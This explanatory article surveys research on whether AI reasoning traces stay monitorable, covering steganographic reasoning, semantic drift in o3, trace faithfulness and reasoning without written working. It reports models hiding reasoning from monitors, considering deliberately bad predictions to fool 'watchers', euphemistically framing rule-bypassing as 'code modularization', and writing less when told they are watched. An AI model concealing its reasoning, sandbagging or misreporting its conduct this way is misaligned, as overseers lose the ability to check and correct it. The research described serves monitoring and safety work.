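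Other models gave less clear results. Nemotron's running totals followed the error 28% of the time and returned to the correct sequence 43% of the time. With only three possible values, random choice would have followed the error about a third of the time, so there is little reason to think Nemotron generally read its hidden working, even though it had learned to write it accurately. On the shell game, gpt-oss-120B followed the error 39% of the time and returned to the correct sequence 18% of the time, but many of its values fitted neither. The altered text was also unlike anything the models had produced in training, which may have disrupted their output. Schulz and colleagues consider the results good but inconclusive evidence that the successful models computed through the hidden text, and the packing runs support this conclusion best.

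### Why the combination might be harder than its parts

Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is difficult because of how much a model has to do while producing a single token. For messaging, the model writes the main answer and encodes a value that the prompt supplies. For encoded reasoning, it reads the previous value, works out the next one and encodes that, with no main answer to write. Steganographic reasoning requires all of this at once. A model may be able to do each part separately but lack the internal mechanisms to do them together.

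This would explain why the packing problem is easy. Whether item A goes into a given attempt is supposed to be arbitrary, so the model can make that choice without thinking about packing. At those points the problem is almost the same as encoded reasoning, but the text looks innocent. But the experiments weren't designed to test this explanation, and the packing problem differs from the other main tasks in several ways, including its repetitive format.

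If it is right, the danger depends heavily on what the visible text is about. An essay limits the choice of words almost everywhere, though it still leaves room for a hidden message, as the choice between synonyms showed. A long search through arbitrary candidates involves choices that hardly matter to the visible task. Schulz and colleagues warn that the transcripts of AI agents contain many such choices, such as variable names in code. Evidence from mathematical answers is therefore only limited reassurance about a coding agent's trace.

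### Two other attempts

The best earlier evidence of steganographic reasoning came from Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*. They found that frontier models could hide messages, and that GPT-4.5 did slightly better on a task like the lamp problem when it tried to hide its working in the first letters of its sentences (75.6%) than when it didn't (72.1%).

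GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. Two improved, by 12.1 and 8.5 percentage points. But the instructions for hiding the reasoning also explained the side task more fully than the baseline prompt. When the baseline prompt included the same explanation, the gains shrank to 4.7 and 4.4 points.

A larger test confirmed these smaller gains were real, but the hidden text doesn't seem to have caused them. The states decoded from the models' sentences were right no more often than chance, and the models weren't more likely to answer correctly when their encoding was better. Schulz and colleagues suspect that trying to encode each move made the models work through the task one move at a time, though they didn't test this. Their results don't prove the same thing happened in GPT-4.5, but they remove most of the reason to treat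 its small gain as steganographic reasoning.

The other attempt, described in the forum post *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, did not require the text to look innocent. The goal was for a small model to solve math problems with reasoning that was both useful and unreadable. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct answers and for text that another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated as illegible. Some runs lasted about 4,000 steps, in which the model generated roughly a billion tokens.

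None of the runs produced what the experimenter wanted. With a weak grader, the model learned to pad ordinary reasoning with gibberish. With a stronger grader, it wrote gibberish that didn't help it, and its accuracy stayed well below what it achieved with even very short legible reasoning. In another run, it kept writing normal mathematics.

This seems to conflict with Schulz and colleagues' experiments, in which models quickly learned encoded reasoning. But those models were tracking a lamp, a running total or a ball, which takes only a few symbols. The model in the post had to invent a private notation for mathematics in general, which would have to express equations, assumptions, corrections and much else. Encoded reasoning may therefore be easy to learn only when the reasoning is very simple. The post's author also warns that the model was weak and the training small, and one commenter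 estimated that the training was between ten and a thousand times too small for the model to develop such a notation.

The author also published these results in an appendix to *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, a study of whether models could reason about malicious tasks without a monitor noticing. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, monitoring both the reasoning and the outputs prevented models of the time from doing this. The study concludes that reasoning a monitor would miss was highly unlikely to emerge unless someone deliberately trained for it. It adds that this finding does not justify training production models against monitors of their reasoning, because developers train those models with far more computing power than the experiments used.

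### Why has nobody reported it in a production model?

Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, published on 4 December 2026 by Shiromani and co-authors including Schulz, still discussed it as something that "would fundamentally undermine" monitoring. The lack of sightings is weaker evidence of rarity than it would be for most behaviours, because successful steganographic reasoning is by definition hard to see. It is stronger evidence if there are independent reasons to expect the behaviour to be rare. Schulz and colleagues offer three: training puts little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models have poor control over the trace, and the skill is difficult.

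Training may put little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, because developers generally accept that they shouldn't penalise what models write in their traces. But they don't always manage to follow this practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several lapses at Anthropic, and warns that a later model trained on the affected model's traces could partly inherit its obfuscated thinking. These accidents don't show that any model learned to reason steganographically, but they do show that the pressure depends on how carefully companies run their training, so outsiders can't assume it is low.

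The second explanation is about *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its trace contains. A model that can't keep a forbidden word out of its trace probably can't disguise a whole calculation there. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) found that controllability was poor.

That reassurance is weakening, because OpenAI's November 2026 study found that training can increase this control. The researchers call controllability an imperfect proxy for monitorability. Still, based on controllability and models' ability to reason without a trace, they predict that traces will become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

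The AI Security Institute tested whether models could leave certain content out of their reasoning when told to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute's technical report from December, found that some aspects of monitorability were weakening faster than the researchers had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting the specified content, but they still had trouble keeping it out of traces that ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and the institute gave no figures for how often they omit content this way in ordinary use.

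Leaving a step out is also much easier than hiding it in a form the model can still use. A model that omits a step has to manage without it or work it out internally. To reason steganographically, it has to put the step in the text in a way that it can use but the reader can't see. If models get better at leaving steps out, that removes one obstacle to steganographic reasoning, but it doesn't show that they can do it.

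The third explanation, that the skill is hard, has the most direct experimental support. Schulz and colleagues removed the other two obstacles by explicitly asking models for the behaviour and having them do it in the answer, and most models still failed on tasks other than the packing problem. The side tasks were also far simpler than anything a model would need to hide while planning sabotage.

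It is less clear how long this will last. Schulz and colleagues couldn't afford large reinforcement-learning runs on frontier models, so they tested those models only with prompts and examples, the weakest of the three methods. GPT-5.5 was the only model that succeeded from a prompt, and the larger Qwen model succeeded with final-answer rewards while the smaller one failed. The July 2026 tests did not include GPT-6 Astra, which can do considerably more than earlier models without writing anything down. If the obstacle is the amount of work a model can do per token, a more capable model might overcome it. The researchers may also have missed an easy scheme that works in any text, though they think this is unlikely because the models also failed with schemes that the models designed themselves.

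It is therefore reasonable to doubt that a model like those in the study is carrying out a long hidden calculation in the wording of ordinary prose. There is much less reason to doubt it for newer models, or for traces full of arbitrary choices. Schulz and colleagues ask the safety teams at frontier companies to repeat the reinforcement-learning experiments on their own models, which outsiders can't afford to do.

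## Can familiar words in a trace come to mean something else?

Steganographic reasoning is hard because a model has to write innocent-looking text while carrying out a hidden calculation. *Semantic drift*, in which a model gradually comes to use an ordinary word for something new during training, doesn't require the model to do both at once. The model's sentences can stay grammatical and sensible, but a reader who takes the word in its usual sense will misunderstand them. The best evidence for semantic drift comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

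### Two kinds of odd wording in o3

Some of o3's odd wording is easy to notice. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes an o3 trace in which a question about how someone will check the model's work is followed by "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Other traces repeat "disclaim" or "overshadow" ten times or more.

These words are common in o3's traces, although people still argue about how typical the published excerpts are. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues studied scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers wouldn't approve of. They found that "overshadow" appeared up to about 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as in ordinary web text. The odd words were also more common when o3 answered graduate-level science questions than in the tests for scheming, so they don't seem to be a special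 vocabulary for deception.

Another kind of odd wording is much easier to miss. 1a3orn's example is a trace in which o3 considers giving deliberately bad predictions while aiming "to appear plausible to watchers". 1a3orn takes "watchers" to mean people who might be looking at the trace, and calls the usage slightly idiosyncratic. One commenter thought it was religious language, the kind a person might use when imagining supernatural beings who can read minds. Another thought it just meant that somebody was likely to read the text. An English speaker can understand the sentence well enough to keep reading without choosing between these interpretations.

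The term "autop" falls somewhere between the two. In o3's traces it appears in phrases such as "OpenAI autop grader" and "autop-run", apparently for almost anything to do with the software that runs a test. One guess is that it comes from AutoPrompt, a method published in 2020. The model hardly used the term at first but used it much more as training went on. A reader who doesn't know what "autop" means will at least notice that the term is unfamiliar.

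### How "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" changed

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked at how o3 came to use the less noticeable kind of word. They were studying what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will reward, grade or monitor it even though the scenario doesn't mention this. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use of the released models but was common in the tests.

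They compared checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training. The checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve o3's capabilities and included no alignment tests among its tasks. OpenAI had not yet given the model any safety training. Over this stretch, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

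To study the vocabulary, Schoen and Nitishinskaya used five scenarios:

- a survey about power-seeking, in which the model gives private answers and then has to send a copy to a safety board;
- a quiz on which a high score would stop the model's deployment;
- a log in which the model has to record readings that exceed a limit;
- a programming task that is impossible to complete;
- a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect.

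They classified each use of four words, "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", by whether it referred to something outside the scenario's story. At early checkpoints, o3 rarely used the words. As training continued, it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to oversight or feedback outside the story.

This could happen without any word changing its meaning. "Reward" is the standard technical term for the score a model receives in training, so a model that starts thinking about its training will use it more. The share of outside references would then rise because the model had changed the subject. "Scoreboard" and "aggregator" are better evidence of semantic drift, since few people would choose either word for the system that grades an AI model. But even these words appeared so rarely at first that their early uses give only a rough idea of what the model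 meant by them.

Longer traces don't seem to explain the change. In the log scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the traces stayed about the same.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that the terms "required extensive manual review to spot", unlike "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which a comparison with web text can pick out as extreme outliers. Since a frequency count can only show that a model uses a word too often, someone has to read the passages to work out whether the word now refers to something else. These reviewers had the advantage of knowing how the tests worked and how OpenAI had trained the model.

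### Later models

The published figures for later models mostly measure things a reader would notice. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 coding model, the evaluation company Apollo Research reports how many of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script.

| Model | Share of reasoning tokens in a non-Latin script | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
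| GPT-5.2 (one version) | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

The rate for GPT-5.3-Codex is about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones and were more frequent when the model was stuck in repetitive loops. Foreign words make a trace harder for an English speaker to read, but a word that keeps its dictionary meaning hasn't undergone semantic drift and is easy to translate.

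OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case closer to the "watchers" problem. One test gives a model a programming task that it can't complete without breaking a rule, then has a second model judge from the trace whether the first one cheated. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to describe its workaround openly as bypassing the rule. Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary "code modularization", which normally means dividing a program into self-contained parts.

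OpenAI calls this "mildly euphemistic framing" and says it isn't necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment. It attributes most of the difference in the test to where the monitor drew the line between cheating and honest work. Astra may have been using "modularization" in its normal sense to put its conduct in a better light, which differs from giving the word a settled new meaning. In both cases, the reader sees a familiar word and gets a mistaken idea of what the model is doing. The system card also reports that metagaming in Astra's traces rose slightly during training, by an amount that varied between sets of tasks.

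### Why would a model's wording change?

Researchers disagree about the causes of odd wording, partly because few outsiders know how companies train their models. The main explanations are compatible, and different ones may be right for different words.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Outcome-based training lets wording drift | New uses appear during reinforcement learning, and separate training runs develop different ones |
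| Safety fine-tuning added the repetitive strings | The strings are rare before safety training and common after it |
| Later models learned the wording from earlier models' traces | The same odd words recur across generations, unless developers remove them from the training data |
| Models imitate human shorthand | The odd forms look like people's rough notes, including habits that are no use to a model |
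| Models develop a more efficient private language | The odd forms save tokens or improve answers, and removing them makes the model worse |

#### Drift under outcome-based training

Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for using words as people do. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turn this into a theorem. Let P(z, y | x) be the probability that a person given the prompt x would write the trace z and the answer y, and let π(z, y | x) be the model's probability of doing so. They define language drift as

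LD(π) = Eₓ [ Σ P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

where Eₓ is an average over prompts and the sum runs over every possible trace and answer. This is the relative entropy that Cachin used for hidden messages, with human writing in the place of ordinary letters.

Suppose people write "minus" and "take away" equally often, and a model matches them in every other respect. If the model's share of "minus" fell to 1%, it would have drifted by 1.6 nats, and if the share fell to one in a million, by 6.2 nats. The drift could grow without limit and never change the reward. Fine-tuning on worked solutions limits the drift because it pulls the model towards a fixed set of examples, which are a fixed distance from human writing.

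However, this measure treats all departures from human writing the same, whether or not they would confuse a reader. A model that never wrote "minus" would have drifted infinitely far by this measure, but its traces would still be clear. The theorem shows that the reward doesn't prevent drift, but not that drift will happen or that it will change what words mean.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. The proof doesn't require the trace to change at all, so it doesn't show that developers must choose between readable traces and capable models. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the single likeliest answer. People sometimes give other answers, so measured drift goes to infinity as the model becomes certain. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, and that they haven't established how much drift training requires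 in practice.

They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that wrote human-like traces would write wrong reasoning followed by right answers. They argue that the words in the trace must then have changed their meaning. But the model could instead have ignored the trace and worked out the answer internally.

In their experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than fine-tuning when a task required behaviour that the original model couldn't already produce. Models trained in separate runs from the same starting model and data also came to use language differently. If this holds for larger models, even a model with the same training might be unable to read another's trace. In one example, a small model answering a school maths problem wrote about the cost of a dog when the relevant quantity was the cost of grooming it. The sentence was ordinary English but referred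 to the wrong thing. With a model that small, it is hard to tell a new use of words from a mistake.

Sullivan and Koller cite older evidence that meanings can shift in this way. In a 2020 study by Lazaridou and colleagues, the meanings of words changed as simpler language models were trained with reinforcement learning to play communication games with each other.

#### Safety training and the repetitive strings

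In o3, capabilities training seems to have changed the meanings of ordinary words such as "watchers", and safety training seems to have produced most of the gibberish, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". In traces from checkpoints before the safety training, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" already refer to things outside the story, but the repetitive strings are far rarer. This timing suggests that the two changes are not an early and a late stage of the same process.

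This surprised some researchers who had studied the traces, because o3's safety training included fine-tuning on the traces themselves, which one might expect to make them more readable. It doesn't contradict Sullivan and Koller's result about fine-tuning, because their limit depends on how far the examples are from human writing and can be very high even when finite.

The early traces weren't clear either. One person who has read many models' traces finds them harder to follow than those of any other company's models, even without the loops. A researcher who worked with them compared them to a personal shorthand that had evolved over time and that nobody else could read.

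#### Accidents and inheritance

Odd words can also spread by accident, because reinforcement learning rewards every token in a successful attempt, including any that contributed nothing. 1a3orn calls these useless tokens "spandrels", a term biologists use for by-products of evolution. When Meta's researchers trained a coding model, gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but it could become more common later if some attempts that contained it succeeded.

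Later models may inherit unusual uses of words from earlier ones, because companies can train a new model on an older one's traces before its own reinforcement learning begins. Excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of the same strange words as o3's traces, including "marinade" and "illusions". Independent drift would be unlikely to produce the same words in all three models. But the models may also share a base model, which could explain the overlap without any training on o3's traces.

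Fine-tuning a new model on an earlier model's traces could also keep its traces readable. Recent Claude models reason in fairly ordinary English, and Anthropic fine-tuned some of them on traces from earlier models whose traces it had trained directly. A new model might start with clear English, and later training might do little to change that.

#### Human shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2

Traces from DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model whose weights are public, look at first like the beginnings of a private language. Its training penalized long traces and rewarded keeping to one language. One analyst gave it puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As the traces went on, the model wrote more tersely, dropping verbs and the spaces after commas. It also began to shorten the animals' names, writing "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish".

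The abbreviations saved no tokens in the examples the analyst checked, which is evidence against the idea that the model developed them to escape the length penalty. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat" and "Bird" are one token each whether or not they are abbreviated. When the analyst wrote out the abbreviated words in a longer passage, its length fell from 92 tokens to 89.

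People abbreviate words to save letters, and the model appears to have copied the habit even though it gained nothing by it. The occasional Chinese in such traces also suggests that models copy human habits. In one trace, a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". The final characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*, and people who type Chinese by pronunciation can easily choose the wrong one. A model doesn't use a keyboard, so it had probably learned the mistake from text that people typed.

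This is good evidence against an efficient new language in the passages the analyst examined, but it rests on a small number of examples. It also provides little evidence about semantic drift, because "dg" still means dog and the model introduces the abbreviation before using it. Even if a trace's language originated in human writing, it might not be readable, since many people can't read their own old notes.

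It is less clear whether o3's strings did anything useful. When one user asked o3 to think about eight of its strange words until it understood them, it tried counting letters and finding synonyms, then wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times, then tried shifting letters along the alphabet. Such repetition would be a very inefficient way to encode information. But a model might be able to use text in its trace that it can't explain when asked, so the experiment doesn't show that the words were always useless.

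#### Is drift the default?

The disagreement is now mainly about what happens when developers do nothing to keep traces readable. One side expects words to drift significantly from their usual meanings, and points to o3 and to DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an earlier model that mixed English with Chinese after reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, the traces became more readable and performance fell slightly. This side thinks a company whose models write tidy English has probably trained their traces to look that way, whether or not it meant to.

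The other side replies that o3 is the exception. Many companies' models, including some more capable than o3, write much clearer traces, so strange language can't be necessary for good reasoning. This side also objects that the drift theory is hard to test if its supporters can attribute every readable trace to some undisclosed pressure. OpenAI did apply pressure to o3's traces in safety training, and this apparently made them worse.

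Neither side has the experiment that would settle this, which is a large training run with no pressure on the trace and a starting point that outsiders can inspect. Drift during outcome-based training is the best explanation available for "watchers" and similar words, because the change occurred during that training and before the safety training. But this evidence, though detailed, comes from one run. OpenAI has seen metagaming increase in more recent runs too, but that doesn't necessarily mean the vocabulary changed in the same way.

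### What a fluent reader misses

In an invented example, a model in the log scenario is deciding whether to falsify a reading at a water treatment plant and writes, "The aggregator may compare these values later." A reader would probably take "aggregator" to mean plant software that collects sensor readings, and conclude that the model was thinking about the plant. If the word had come to mean the program that scores the model, the sentence would show the model deciding how to behave based on what that program might detect. The difference matters to someone judging whether the model can be trusted without supervision.

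The reader doesn't question "aggregator" because they already have a meaning for it that fits the story. They would have stopped at gibberish, translated a Chinese word, and asked what "autop" meant. An AI grader that scores traces for legibility would have no reason to mark the sentence down either, since the language is clear and the reasoning is easy to follow.

Semantic drift can also distort measurements of how a model changes. In the log scenario, the share of o3's traces with metagaming fell from 54.9% at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that o3 may have learned either to behave well for good reasons or not to write its metagaming down, and that they are still working on ways to distinguish the two. The measured metagaming rate would also have fallen if o3 had started to use words that the monitor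 didn't recognise. There is no evidence that this happened, but a monitor that searched for "grader" and "reward" would miss "scoreboard" unless someone had already worked out what it meant.

A reader is more likely to notice that a word's meaning has shifted by comparing traces from different situations. "Aggregator" seems natural in a trace about sensor readings at a water plant. If it also appeared in a trace about a prisoner's dilemma, where there is nothing to aggregate, a reader might wonder what the model meant by it. Someone who had read only the water plant trace would have no reason to wonder, however carefully they read it.

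## Does a readable trace show how the model reached its answer?

A reader can understand every word of a trace and still be wrong about which parts affected the answer. Readers use the meaning of the text to infer which steps depend on which, as they would in an ordinary argument. For example, they assume that a conclusion rests on the premises just before it, and that a number in a sum comes from wherever it last appeared. But the model may have used the text differently, or worked out the answer through steps it didn't write down.

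### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this directly in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They had two models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, write traces for 15 simple maths word problems. They took one sentence of a trace as a target, deleted only one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the target as depending on the deleted sentence. The model always output its most likely next token, so random sampling couldn't explain a change.

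Eighty native English speakers with university degrees answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the only one of the four whose deletion had changed the target. As a hint, they also saw what the model had written in place of the target after that deletion. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither education nor experience with AI made a clear difference.

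Agreement between readers was not a reliable sign that they were right, either. When at least half the participants chose the same sentence for a question, that sentence was the right one 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, and 40% according to its introduction.

One of the problems shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. How far does he run in a week? The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. The target sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and these are the four options, slightly shortened.

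| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | Okay, James is doing sprints. |
| B | The problem gives 3 sprints, 3 times a week, of 60 m each. |
| C | Let me break this down step by step. |
| D | First, the components. |

The correct answer is C. B contains the 60 metres, but when Levy and colleagues deleted it, the model could still find that figure in the question, which they had left in place. C apparently led the model to list the facts one at a time, even though it looks like filler. Without C, the model started to write about what it should find first.

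The example also shows that the measure is narrow. Deleting C changed the next sentence but didn't necessarily change the answer, and the models got all 15 problems right. Someone who chose B was wrong about what prompted the sentence, but may still have understood how the model got to 540.

The problem is worse when facts are repeated, as they often are in traces. B and the question both give the length of a sprint, so deleting either one might change nothing, even if the model couldn't reach its answer with both deleted. Deleting one sentence at a time will therefore miss many of the dependencies that a reader would correctly see. The method may be better at detecting the influence of remarks such as C, which steer the model and have no duplicate. So the participants may have done badly partly because the method missed the dependencies that people are good at spotting.

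Always choosing the most likely token can also make the method overstate a dependence. If two possible next sentences were almost equally likely, a deletion that only slightly changed their probabilities could switch which one the model writes, and the method would count this as a full dependence.

The problems were also easy enough that the models may not have needed their traces. On a similar set of problems, GPT-5.5 later got 84% right without writing any reasoning. People might do better or worse with traces the model depends on. The small margin over guessing is uncertain too, because everyone answered the same 50 questions, and another 50 might have given a different result.

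Levy and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental gap between how people interpret reasoning traces and how models use them. Their experiment is good evidence against readers' claims that one sentence in a trace led the model to the next, but much weaker evidence that readers misunderstand how a model solves a hard problem.

### Running the model again from each point

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each reasoning step changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which is closer to what an evaluator wants to know.

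Let s be the question together with everything the model has written so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches a particular answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same probability once it has also written a. The step's *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The answer can be the correct one or the one the original trace ended with. Du and colleagues mostly used the original trace's answer, which lets researchers study how a model reached a wrong answer.

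To estimate the probabilities, the researchers cut the trace off at a point, had the model finish it about 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same answer. If 26 of 50 continuations reach that answer when the cut comes just before a step, and 47 of 50 when it comes just after, the estimates are 52% and 94%, and the step's advantage is the difference, 0.42.

Du and colleagues found a step with about this advantage in a long attempt at a geometry problem. The model wrote, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and then identified a sign error in one of its coordinates. Eighty-five steps earlier, it had written that the problem setup might contain an error and that it would check again. That earlier remark did not change its chance of reaching the final answer.

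Du and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that the two self-checks look equally important from the text alone, since the later one names a specific place to look. But many specific suspicions turn out to be unfounded, and a reader couldn't have known from the wording that this one would raise the model's chances by 42 percentage points.

If the true probability is 50%, an estimate from fifty continuations will typically be off by about 7 points, and the difference between two such estimates by about 10. A trace with hundreds of steps would contain many apparent jumps that were just noise, so Du and colleagues looked for lasting shifts, which let them combine the estimates from neighbouring steps. They called a step *consequential* only if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points.

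By this standard, consequential steps were fairly rare. Traces for problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, almost always had at least one, but traces for easier problems were less likely to have any. Levy and colleagues took their 15 problems from GSM8K, the easiest set. If few steps in such traces affect the answer, it is less surprising that people couldn't say which sentences mattered.

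#### How well can AI judges find the steps that matter?

Du and colleagues then had AI judges read the traces and try to pick out the consequential steps. They compared the judges' scores with those of a baseline that used only the frequency of such steps, and with a *noise ceiling*, the best score any judge could expect given the errors in the measurements.

Capable judges beat the baseline but remained well below the ceiling. Critics, which are models fine-tuned for the task, did better. They came close to the ceiling on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but achieved only a small part of what the ceiling would have allowed on traces that ended in a correct one.

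Du and colleagues found that in wrong answers, the steps that most often proved crucial were those stating the final answer. When the model's thinking mode, which makes it reason at greater length, was off, the model often seemed to make up a wrong answer at the very end instead of building up to it. Critics could find many of these steps just by looking for the final answer, which may partly explain why they did so well on wrong answers. In correct answers, the crucial steps were more often expressions of uncertainty, self-checks and calculations. Steps of these kinds can occur anywhere and often make no difference.

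The judges' failures don't prove that the information was missing from the text, since a better judge might find more. But there is reason to expect any reader to struggle, because advantage depends on all the ways the model might have continued, and a trace records only one of them.

Suppose two models write exactly the same trace. The first would have reached the answer almost every time, while the second usually fails and succeeded this time because of a lucky step in the middle. No reader could tell the models apart from the text. Sampling fifty continuations from each point in the trace would easily distinguish them, because the second model's success rate would jump at the lucky step.

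#### What a low advantage can hide

A step with no advantage may still have been necessary. In the pen problem, a capable model would write "Seven boxes of 12 make 84 pens", or something equivalent, in nearly every attempt. Its chance of answering correctly is therefore close to 100% before it writes the sentence, and writing it doesn't raise that chance. But the model might fail if it couldn't write down the 84.

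The same caution applies to a result from Du and colleagues. When they turned on their smallest model's thinking mode, the share of traces in which it had a better than even chance of reaching the correct answer from beginning to end rose from 24% to 61%. They interpret this as the model having effectively solved more of the problems before it began to respond. But each continuation from the start includes a complete new attempt at the reasoning, so a good chance at the start could mean that the model already had the answer or that it could reliably work it out in writing.

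Resampling also needs a lot of computing power, since a trace of 300 steps takes 15,000 continuations. The evaluator has to restart the model from the middle of its reasoning, which outsiders can do with public models but usually not with the leading companies' models.

Even a large advantage shows only that writing the step made a difference, not that the model used the step's apparent meaning. Paraphrase tests are meant to establish whether it did. An evaluator has to remove the trace to find out whether the model needed to write anything at all.

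### Work that leaves no text

In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small Transformers to write rows of dots before answering certain artificial problems. The models did better with the dots than without them. The dots contained no information about the problem, but a Transformer runs its calculations at every token, so the extra tokens let it do more computation before answering. But it was hard to train the models to use the dots, and it wasn't clear that ordinary language models could do anything similar.

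By 2026, at least one model could. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, reports tests in which OpenAI's Astra model had to answer without writing any reasoning ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). In some tests, the question included a line of filler that counted up from 1. Without filler, Astra scored 77.1% on competition mathematics and 89.4% on graduate-level science questions, after a correction for guessing.

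| Filler counted up to | Change in mathematics score, in percentage points | Change in science score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 | +6.5 | +1.1 |
| 100 | +9.5 | +3.7 |
| 500 | +12.4 | +3.7 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 | +2.7 |

The gains in mathematics are well outside the margin of error at 50 and above, but most of the gains in science could be due to chance. Filler doesn't always help. On one test of strategic scheming, counting to 10 lowered Astra's score by 14.2 points.

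An ordinary-looking trace consists of extra tokens, just as a list of numbers does, and would presumably give the model the same room for extra computation. If so, a model could benefit from writing a sensible paragraph without using what the paragraph says. A reader would naturally credit the paragraph's argument for that benefit, a mistake they wouldn't make with a list of numbers.

#### How much can models do without writing?

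In the AI Security Institute's December report, Taylor and colleagues measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models that the institute tested managed only problems that would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes.

The forum post describes an attempt to measure the same ability across 37 sets of tasks, from logic puzzles to programming. It estimates each model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person would take to do a task that the model has an even chance of completing. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Astra was harder to measure because it scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. Its estimate depends heavily on how one accounts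 for the missing long tasks.

| Method, using the 31 sets with short answers | Astra's estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the results as they are | 150 minutes |
| Add ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assume Astra fails all of them | 19 minutes |
| Leave out the sets that Astra had almost completely solved | 9 minutes |

The experimenters think Astra's true horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. One commenter objected to the imaginary tasks, because the existing results suggested that Astra might succeed on about half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. The commenter would conclude only that the horizon, if Astra has a meaningful one, is probably above eight minutes. This seems fair, since the upper end of the range comes largely from an assumption about tasks nobody ran.

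A single horizon also doesn't show how uneven Astra's abilities are. Without written reasoning, Astra got 77% on competition mathematics, up from 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, up from 1%. But it solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are similar grids with added arithmetic. Its horizon also depends on the success rate required. At 80%, it was only about a minute and a half, even with the ten imaginary sets included.

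Still, the increase came much sooner than the experimenters had expected. In an earlier paper with data up to April 2026, they predicted that the horizon might exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

These tests show what a model can do when it isn't allowed to write. When it is free to write, it may still put its working in the trace, either from habit or because doing so makes it more reliable. But this can depend on the circumstances. For example, 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them they were being monitored.

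### Does hard reasoning have to appear in the trace?

The argument from necessity is that a model that can do 20 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out its reasoning still needs the trace as working memory for tasks that take more serial steps. Du and colleagues cite 2025 work by Scott Emmons and others, and by Sydney Von Arx, as evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

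Results from easy problems may therefore not carry over to hard ones. The model could have had the answer to the sprint problem already, without needing the trace. That is much less likely for a problem that the same model always fails without a trace and usually solves with one. Evaluators can check this by running the model with and without a trace, although it might fail on purpose when it has to answer directly.

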